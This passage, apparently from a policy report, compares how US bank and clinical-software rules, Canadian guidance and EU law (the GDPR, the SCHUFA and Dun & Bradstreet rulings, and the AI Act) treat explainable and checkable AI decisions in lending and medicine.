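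On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management.

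Interpretability is a small part of the new text. The agencies want banks to examine whether a model is conceptually sound, and they suggest that when the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank may therefore compare an opaque model's results with another model's instead of finding out how the opaque model produces them. On documentation, the agencies now say only that adequate records help to support good management. Neither the interpretability guidance nor the documentation guidance requires a bank to give up accuracy.

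A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance on the ground that they are new and changing quickly. Generative AI includes language models, and agentic AI means systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The guidance therefore covers a gradient-boosting credit model but would not cover a language model that assessed the same applicant. The lender would have to give a refused applicant reasons in either case, because Regulation B applies whatever technology the lender uses.

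The agencies promised to ask the public for information about AI and model risk "in the near future". The request was still only planned in May 2026, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), and there is no sign that they have published it since. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for a review of whether existing guidance is fit for the future.

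*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine examination, including how banks govern it, what risks their suppliers bring, and how they would shut a system off. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a new set of questions, document requests and risk levels for examiners at state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks.

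In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners the most detailed document so far, a framework for generative and agentic systems, including those that banks use for credit decisions. The framework calls these systems "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence". The OCC suggests that examiners judge a system by the possible consequences of failure, its independence and the degree of human oversight, not by its technical sophistication, so choosing a simpler model does not automatically count in a bank's favor.

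Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that explainability is one of many factors a bank could consider when it classifies a system's risk. The OCC acknowledges that opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, but the framework creates no new requirements. It mostly covers documentation and records of use, such as lists of permitted actions, test results and the names of responsible managers.

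Canada's approach is broader. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline defines models to include AI and machine learning, with no exemption for generative systems. It applies to institutions of any size, although OSFI expects less of those whose models pose less risk. Under the guideline, institutions should consider explainability, among other qualities, when they develop and review models. OSFI's guidelines are not statutes either, but it expects institutions to follow them and can supervise more closely those that do not. A Canadian bank that wants to use a language model in lending will therefore have to decide how much explanation the task needs, whereas SR 26-2 leaves that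 question to American banks. The Canadian bank may still be able to meet that need with a post-hoc explanation.

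## Clinical software in the United States: an exemption for reviewable advice and a repealed disclosure rule

Congress rewards medical software makers for advice that users can check, whereas lenders risk a lawsuit if they give refused applicants poor reasons. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that advises doctors and nurses can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, they can review the basis of the advice for themselves. A separate federal rule, in force since January 2025, requires makers of health record software to disclose how they built and tested their predictive tools. The government repealed that rule in October 2026, effective December 28.

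### The exemption

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the legal definition of a device is broad enough to include software that only recommends a treatment. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance does not bind anyone, but developers study it because FDA decides which products to pursue. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

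1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
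4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Only the last criterion concerns checking. The rule about images and signals excludes many products from the exemption, no matter how easy their answers are to check. For example, a program that measures a possible tumor on a scan is a device, as is one that finds an irregular heartbeat in a heart trace. Most of the AI devices that FDA has authorized analyze images, so making their answers easier to check would not have exempted them. A program that uses blood pressure readings from ordinary appointments can still qualify.

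An example shows what reviewable advice could look like at its best. Suppose a program recommends a treatment dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, for a woman of 80 who weighs 55 kg. Her blood creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is 1.5 mg per deciliter. A standard formula estimates how quickly her kidneys clear it:

(140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine) × 0.85 for women = (60 × 55) ÷ (72 × 1.5) × 0.85 ≈ 26 ml per minute

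Below 30, the dose on the drug's label is one injection a day instead of two. If the program shows the inputs, the formula and the passage from the label, a pharmacist can check the advice in about a minute. If the program had left out the factor for women, it would have calculated about 31 and recommended twice the daily dose, and the pharmacist could have seen why.

Suppose a neural network puts the same woman's risk of serious bleeding at 14%. Its developer can list the inputs, describe the training data and report how accurate the network was in tests, but the pharmacist still cannot tell whether 14% is right for this woman.

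### What a developer has to show

The FDA first issued final guidance on the exemption in 2022. It published a revised version on January 6, 2026, and replaced that with another on January 29. Several law firms compared the January 6 version with the 2022 one.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that the software or its labeling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs in order to meet the reviewability criterion. It should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. Katten, another law firm, adds that the software should give the clinician relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown.

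Most of this is documentation, which can't reveal an error in one patient's recommendation. Only the patient-specific information gives a clinician something to check, and how much it helps depends on the model. A clinician can use the inputs and the formula to redo the enoxaparin program's whole calculation, but a list of the neural network's inputs leaves out the most important step, which is how the network gets from them to a recommendation. The statutory test also depends on what the software is intended to do, not on the share of its errors that clinicians catch (d in the break-even model).

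Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, write that the disclosures FDA seemed to expect in 2022 were almost impossible to provide, particularly for developers with proprietary methods to protect. They and the law firm Covington describe these changes:

| Subject | 2022 guidance | January 6, 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation instead of a list of options | Makes the software a device | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
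| A risk score for a specific disease | Makes the software a device | FDA gives examples of scores it will leave alone |
| Account of the algorithm | Extensive disclosure | A summary of the general approach, with the most relevant information first |
| Time-critical decisions | Weighed mainly under the recommendation criterion | Weighed mainly under the reviewability criterion |

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* treats software that gives a single recommendation as now eligible for the exemption. Gonzalez and Newberger and Covington read the change more narrowly, and their reading fits FDA's wording better. FDA left its interpretation of the statute unchanged and said it would use "enforcement discretion", meaning that the product may still be a device but FDA will choose not to regulate it. FDA can reverse that choice later, so a developer that relies on it has less security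 than one whose product qualifies for exemption under the statute.

One of FDA's examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA would not require review of this software unless it predicted an event within the next 24 hours or relied on genetic data with no established relevance.

The 2026 changes made the exemption easier to get but tied it less closely to whether answers can be checked. A clinician can follow a simple scorecard but may find a more complex model's score no easier to check than the 14% bleeding risk. A developer can now hope to sell some of these complex scores without device review if it supplies a suitable summary. FDA does limit this, since, as Covington notes, it repeatedly says that recommendations should rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and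 peer-reviewed research.

### Decisions that cannot wait

FDA is reluctant to exempt software for urgent decisions. For example, according to Cooley, the agency counts giving advice that needs a response within 24 hours as a device function. The 2026 guidance moved most of its discussion of urgency to the reviewability criterion, but an article in the National Law Review warns that software for time-critical use is still more likely to count as a device.

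The reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. A clinician with minutes to act may rely on a recommendation even when its basis is on the screen. Cooley objects that doctors routinely make urgent decisions and that FDA supports its concern with only one article, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. Better evidence comes from a 2012 review of clinical studies, in which Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong advice from decision support software made clinicians 26% more likely to decide wrongly than clinicians working without the software.

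This complicates the argument that buyers with the most to lose will pay for checkable answers. In emergency medicine, L (the loss from a missed error) is very high, but so is the value of the time a check takes. If clinicians catch few errors under pressure, a less accurate model that shows its reasoning is a poor choice. FDA in effect makes the same judgment when it refuses the exemption and examines the product itself.

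### What avoiding device review is worth

Most moderate-risk software goes through a 510(k) review, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the FDA's standard fee was about $26,000 for a 510(k) and about $174,000 for a De Novo request, the route for a type of device with no equivalent. Device makers also paid about $11,400 a year to register.

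FDA and the industry have agreed on a target of 112 days for the average 510(k) decision, including the time developers spend answering questions. The De Novo target is 150 days, but it excludes that time, so the actual wait can be much longer.

For a small company, the delay costs far more than the fee. A start-up that spends a hypothetical $500,000 a month would spend about $1.8 million during a 112-day review. Before that, it would have to collect test data and write the application. In 2010 Makower, Meer and Denend surveyed more than 200 medical technology companies and put the average cost of bringing a 510(k) product to market at $31 million, including $24 million for FDA-linked stages. That is probably much too high for advisory software, because the survey covered many physical devices and companies would have done some of the testing anyway. A few million dollars is a more plausible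 value for the exemption, though still a rough guess.

Developers receive most of this benefit once, but a loss of accuracy lasts as long as the product is on sale. Suppose the exemption saves a developer $3 million and its product brings in $20 million a year. If making the advice reviewable lowered accuracy enough to lose 5% of sales, the developer would lose $1 million a year and use up the savings in three years. The exemption also avoids some continuing costs that device makers face, including quality controls and a new application after some major changes to a model, so it is worth more to a company that often retrains its model.

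The developer's reward consists entirely of avoided costs, and no hospital or agency pays it. Patients bear part of the risk because FDA has not examined the product before it reaches them.

### Tools that cite medical literature

The law firm Katten advises developers who want the exemption from device regulation to invest in labeling and screens that support independent clinical judgment. Medical question-answering tools that cite published research seem to fit this advice well. OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions with references to journal articles. It is free to American health professionals and earns money from advertising. Wolters Kluwer has added AI-written answers to UpToDate, a medical reference work that many hospitals buy.

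The exemption does not explain these citations, though. UpToDate cited studies for more than twenty years before Congress passed the Cures Act, because doctors expect a reference work to give its sources. A company entering that market would probably have to include citations even without the exemption. FDA also has not settled how such tools fit the criteria. Covington points out that the January 2026 guidance leaves the status of medical chatbots for clinicians unclear and does not address AI directly, even though FDA's commissioner presented it as a measure to promote AI.

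A citation makes part of an answer checkable. If a tool cites a trial for the claim that a drug lowers the risk of stroke by a fifth, a doctor can open the trial and look for the figure. The doctor must still judge whether the trial's patients resemble their own patient, and whether the tool missed a trial with a different result.

The cited source may also fail to support the statement. In 2025 Wu, Zou and colleagues tested how well general language models, rather than specialized medical products, cited medical references. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. That model is now far out of date, but the result still matters for interpreting the exemption, because a clinician who sees a reference and doesn't open it may trust an answer more without being better able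 to find its mistakes.

A doctor who asks such a tool 20 questions a day and spends three minutes checking the references for each answer gives up an hour. With a free subscription, c is almost entirely the doctor's own time, and the easiest way to save it is not to check. A developer could reduce this time by showing the exact sentence that supports each claim, which needn't make the underlying model less accurate.

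### Whether clinicians use what they see

There is little direct evidence on how often clinicians open the citations in these tools, but an experiment with another kind of explanation gives reason for caution. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they were shown predictions from a deliberately biased model.

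Some clinicians also saw a picture highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased model, the highlighted parts were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an alert clinician could have noticed that something was wrong. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between them and the clinicians who saw no picture was small enough to be due to chance.

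The highlighted X-rays were post-hoc explanations, and interpreting them took some understanding of how such models fail. A pharmacist would find the missing factor in the enoxaparin calculation more easily. So although the experiment shows that a developer can display the basis of a prediction and leave d almost unchanged, it doesn't show that checkable answers are useless to clinicians.

Clinicians do overrule software when reviewing it is their main task. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI screens requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human clinical review, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The system may have been passing doubtful cases to people, as it should. The records do not show how many of the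 reversals corrected an error or whether the AI's explanations helped the reviewers.

### Opaque tools that went through review

Some developers could not use the exemption, or did not need their users to check anything, and went through device review instead. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and indicates whether a primary care clinic should refer the patient to a specialist. Clinic staff usually lack the training to judge the photographs. In a trial that enrolled 900 patients, the system detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others.

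FDA authorized Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route in 2024. The software combines up to 22 measurements to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 24 hours. On patients from hospitals not involved in its development, its AUC was about 0.81. Because sepsis needs urgent treatment, the company could hardly have relied on the exemption, no matter how clearly it presented the score.

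In both cases the FDA accepted evidence of accuracy in place of an answer that the user could verify. A developer with a very accurate but opaque model can therefore pay for a review and keep the model's accuracy. If making answers checkable lowered accuracy by anything like the 20 points in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, most developers would presumably choose the review.

The evidence behind FDA authorizations varies in quality. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that FDA had authorized more than 1,450 AI devices by the end of 2025, and that randomized trials supported fewer than 2% of them. Most public summaries of 510(k) reviews omit details such as sample sizes. A hospital that buys an authorized device may therefore lack a good estimate of a, the share of the device's answers that will be right on the hospital's own patients.

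### Thirty-one facts about each predictive tool

The other federal policy was meant to bring about disclosure about the system as a whole. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in certain Medicare programs, and more than 96% of hospitals use it. A condition of certification is therefore close to a legal requirement.

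ONC introduced its transparency condition in its HTI-1 rule. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that developers did not have to offer predictive tools, but those that did had to give users enough technical information to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

From January 2025 this information took the form of a model card with 31 "source attributes" for each tool, covering its developers and funders, intended patients, known risks, training data, test results and maintenance plan. Developers also had to identify and reduce risks in areas including reliability, privacy and intelligibility. The intelligibility requirement was the closest the rule came to requiring checkable answers, and it set no minimum level for a model to meet.

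A sepsis alarm sold by Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, shows what such a card can and can't do. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis developed in about 6.6% of them. The alarm caught only 33% of those cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the other patients. For every 1,000 stays, that works out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
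|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Only about 12% of alarms were correct. A purchasing committee that saw these numbers on a model card could reject the product or demand a better one. A nurse responding to an alarm can learn from the card that it is probably false, but not whether it is one of the 22 correct alarms or one of the 159 false ones.

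Epic revised the alarm in 2022, before HTI-1 existed, after published evidence of poor performance pushed the company toward greater accuracy. HTI-1 might have produced more such evidence, but a developer could fill in all 31 attributes for any model, however opaque. There is no sign that anyone changed a model's design or accepted lower accuracy to comply. The expense of complying was mainly staff time and software, which developers could pass on to hospitals.

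### Why ONC repealed the requirement

ONC proposed removing the model cards in December 2025, as part of a wider deregulatory rule called HTI-5. It gave four reasons, according to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026). ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, and that the expected benefits had not appeared. It also argued that the requirement burdened innovation and was unfair to certified developers, because their competitors elsewhere in the technology industry did not face it. ONC wrote that it had found no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened an attribute.

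ONC announced the final rule on October 26, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, one reason ONC gave for the repeal was that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. ONC also said that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues more generally that deregulation will give developers more time to meet hospitals' needs and bring more competitors into the market.

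The claim about clinicians is plausible, but the evidence quoted from the proposal is weak, because a lack of public evidence that people opened the cards doesn't show how often they did. The American Medical Informatics Association, whose members work with health data, made this point in its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026), asking which studies ONC had reviewed and how the agency had monitored use. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply, so ONC had less than a year of experience to draw on when it made its proposal.

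It is also unknown how much of the rule's saving comes from the model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports an official estimate of $108.1 million a year, or about $1.55 billion if the savings continue indefinitely and ONC discounts them at 7% a year. That estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven.

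ONC's complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. A certified developer had to spend money on disclosure while an uncertified competitor selling a similar tool did not, which is the kind of competitive disadvantage Leike warned about. California replied that certification makes a product more trusted and more widely used, so certified developers get something in return for the extra work. ONC could have tried to extend the requirement to more companies, though its authority covers only certified software.

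Leaving safety to FDA is a problem because many predictive tools in health records are not regulated as devices, and AMIA observed that FDA's January 2026 guidance had just narrowed the agency's oversight further. Developers relying on the reviewability exemption still have reason to describe their tool's purpose, patients and validation, because FDA recommends it. Some of the same information may survive the repeal, but without a standard format that lets hospitals compare products.

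### Who the readers were

Critics of the repeal said that ONC had misjudged who used the disclosures. In The Regulatory Review, the founder of the company Precoh argues that they mainly served procurement officers, compliance staff and quality committees, who used them to compare suppliers and audit tools already in use. AMIA similarly described model cards as material for a health system's own review of AI, not for decisions at the bedside. The certification criterion supports this view, because in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) a limited set of identified users, not every clinician, activates the tools.

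A committee might read a card once, before thousands of clinicians start using the tool, so how often clinicians open the card would be a poor measure of its value. AMIA's physician members said they might not always look at the information but would distrust a tool that did not offer it. Even an unread disclosure can discourage false claims, because a hospital or prosecutor can later compare it with the tool's performance.

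California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, drew on an inquiry his office began in 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned relied on suppliers' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and generally knew little about how the models worked. Suppliers often treated important details as trade secrets. Bonta argued that the repeal would also make it harder for hospitals to meet their legal duty to look for tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age.

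ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposed rule, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The change to the disclosure requirement was opposed by the American Hospital Association and by the Medical Group Management Association, whose member practices expected to have to assess suppliers' tools on their own. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the model cards wanted to keep them. In response to comments on other parts of the rule, ONC removed 14 criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it still removed the model cards in an accompanying revision. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health record software, welcomed many of the final rule's changes but did not single out the cards.

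Survey results are consistent with the comments. The California Department of Justice cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 78% of physicians said clear explanations and references showing how an AI reaches its decisions would be useful. These are stated preferences, and neither survey asked respondents to accept a higher price or a less accurate tool.

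The repeal will test how much hospitals want the information. They can still require it in their contracts, as some federal agencies do when they buy AI. The Coalition for Health AI has also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. AMIA fears that developers will turn formerly certified features into optional extras that smaller hospitals can't afford. If developers charge separately for model cards, hospitals' purchases will show how much they value documentation, but not how much accuracy they would give up for an answer that a nurse can check.

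## European law: the right to an explanation and the AI Act

American law requires lenders to give a reason when they refuse credit. In European Union law, the right to an explanation depends instead on whether a computer in effect made the decision, so it can cover a loan, a job application or a phone contract. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds duties for companies that make or use AI in sensitive fields, but most of those relevant to checking AI answers will not apply until December 2027.

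### The rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

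Other articles oblige the company to give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under Article 15, the person can ask for this after the decision. None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Only recital 71 does, and it is part of the preamble, which guides courts but is not binding, so lawyers argued for years about whether a right to an explanation existed.

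Recital 71 also calls for appropriate statistical methods and for measures to minimize the risk of errors. It therefore calls for accuracy as well as an explanation, but does not indicate which should take priority if a company cannot fully provide both.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

National courts can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret EU law. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman known as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her credit score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the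 decisions.

If SCHUFA was right that the lender alone had made the decision, only the lender owed OQ an explanation. The lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, that court still had to establish whether the lender had drawn strongly on the score in OQ's case, whether one of the exceptions applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the GDPR's other requirements.

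The ruling affects who pays for explanations. In the United States, the lender owes the applicant reasons and buys reason codes from the score maker. In Europe, the score maker may owe the explanation directly to the applicant, who is not its customer. The cost then falls on the company that designs the model and can make it easier to explain.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the formula

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit inadequate. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain social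 and demographic data equal weight. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, then decided that the company had already said enough, although it had added nothing since losing the case. CK challenged that decision in court.

The Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert to work out what the company should hand over. The expert's list contained:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score
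- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers

With this material, a patient reader could have recalculated CK's score and looked for signs that the company had scored her differently from other people. This is the closest that European litigants have come to asking for a checkable answer. CK had good reason to want it, because the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

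Even the full list would not have shown whether CK would have paid her bills. A credit score is a forecast, so when it is issued, people can check only whether the data are correct and whether the score was calculated from them by the stated rule.

The CJEU took a different approach from the expert. It ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which settled the old argument about recital 71. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles that it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use either to contest a decision. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The CFPB took the same position in a 2022 circular on credit algorithms, which it later withdrew.

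The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept a simpler account that tells the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must let CK verify that the company used the method it described. The CJEU did not adopt that test. It replied that people can check their own data under another part of Article 15, and that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one behind the refusal. CK can therefore check the data used in the calculation, but she largely has to trust the company's account of how it used that data.

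If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much to disclose to the person who requested it. An expert may therefore examine a formula that is withheld from that person. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

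This kind of checking is slow and usually starts with a complaint. OQ complained in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling. CK was still in court more than five years after the 2019 judgment in her favor. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract, so a company that explains its decisions badly may never face a challenge, even though the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Regulators can put more pressure on companies. Within two weeks of the CJEU's ruling in CK's case, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about what the ruling meant for credit scoring.

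### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act applies before anything has gone wrong. It calls the developer of a system the "provider" and the organization that uses it the "deployer". Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring.

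The European Commission's *Article 12*, part of its online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* says the logs are mainly meant to help companies spot risks and monitor the system in use. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. A good log would show exactly what data a credit model received before it refused an applicant. An investigator could use it to find a wrong entry, but not to judge the model's reasoning.

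Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's tested accuracy, limits and known risks. The instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which implies that some high-risk systems will have no such ability. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, from the appliedAI Institute, presents explainability techniques as one way to comply with the article.

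Much depends on how regulators read the word "interpret". In one sense, a loan officer can interpret an output of 0.08 if they know it means an estimated 8% risk of default, even if they have no idea whether 8% is right for this applicant. If regulators accept that sense, documentation will be enough. Stricter regulators could demand some insight into how the model arrived at 8%.

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to understand its limits, interpret its output with the tools available, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in a statute. Awareness is difficult to prove or enforce, and it may not help people find more errors. The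 hospital experiment by Jabbour and colleagues shows that an on-screen explanation can achieve little by itself.

The Act comes closest to requiring a check of each answer in its rules on remotely identifying people by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border work. The rule suits face matches because a person can compare the two pictures. The Act requires no second check of credit scores, and a bank employee has nothing similar to compare them with.

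### Article 86 and its overlap with the GDPR

Articles 12 to 14 mainly help the organization that uses the system, while Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation. This right covers most Annex III systems. It applies when a deployer's decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

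This right can apply even when a human makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions. The SCHUFA ruling narrowed this difference, because a score that largely determines the outcome now counts as an automated decision under the GDPR. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. For this reason, an essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, questioned how much the article would add, though its author thought it could still be useful. Article 86 would add even less for loans, because the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive also entitles borrowers to an explanation of an automated credit assessment.

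BEUC, which represents European consumer organizations and had campaigned for the right to an explanation, has higher hopes for Article 86 in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that consumers cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they cannot understand the algorithm, and that explanations must be good enough to let them do so.

### When the duties apply

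The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the rules for credit scoring and other Annex III uses were due to apply.

| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
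|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | May 25, 2018 | Unchanged |
| AI Act, Article 86 | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| AI Act, Articles 12–14, for Annex III uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 12–14, for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Article 86 kept its original start date because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use the right to an explanation before then. It is uncertain whether a court would agree.

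The Act also largely exempts older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change, but a private lender's system has no such deadline.

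This exemption could discourage the changes the Act is meant to bring about. A developer that rebuilt its credit model in 2028 to make it easier to interpret would make the model subject to the Act, while a competitor that left an opaque model unchanged would remain exempt. The advantage of keeping an old model would fade as it lost accuracy and needed replacing.

Lawmakers may also change the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, among other changes, clarifying that a company can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed on their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament were to follow (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In mid-November the German news site netzpolitik.org still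 described the changes as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*). Articles 15 and 22 therefore remain as the CJEU interpreted them.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank automatically refuses Claire a loan because a black-box model scored her 540, below the cutoff of 590. As in the earlier lending example, the model subtracts 40 points for several recent credit applications, and 60 points only if the applicant has both heavy card use and a short credit history. Claire has all three problems. Someone with none of them would score 640.

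The bank could use SHAP, which would split the 60 points between card use and short history, so Claire's letter would name the recent applications first. If she reapplied once those applications no longer counted, she would score 580 and the bank would refuse her again.

With a counterfactual explanation, the bank would tell her that she would have scored 600 and received the loan if her card use had been lower. The bank produces this explanation by changing one input and running the model again. This is also a post-hoc explanation, and it works with any model, however opaque. It is based on the model's actual output for the changed data, so it is easier to defend as an account of the method that the bank "actually applied".

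The bank can still choose an unhelpful explanation. Claire would also have scored 600 with a longer credit history. A letter that mentioned only this would be true, but it would leave her nothing to do except wait. Neither letter would let her judge whether the 60-point penalty is justified.

| Duty | Would a post-hoc explanation satisfy it in Claire's case? |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Probably, if it is accurate and she can understand it |
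| AI Act, Article 12 | No, because the system needs automatic logs |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Partly, because the developer must also supply accuracy figures, limits and instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Partly, because staff must also be able to monitor the system and override it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Partly, because the bank must also explain what role the score played in its decision |

The bank and the developer can supplement an inadequate post-hoc explanation with logs, instructions and staff procedures. None of the duties clearly requires them to replace the model. Article 13 leaves the most doubt, since a regulator could decide that a model with unreliable explanations is not "sufficiently transparent". Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often give conflicting results for the same prediction, and a bank with two conflicting explanations would struggle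 to show which one describes its model.

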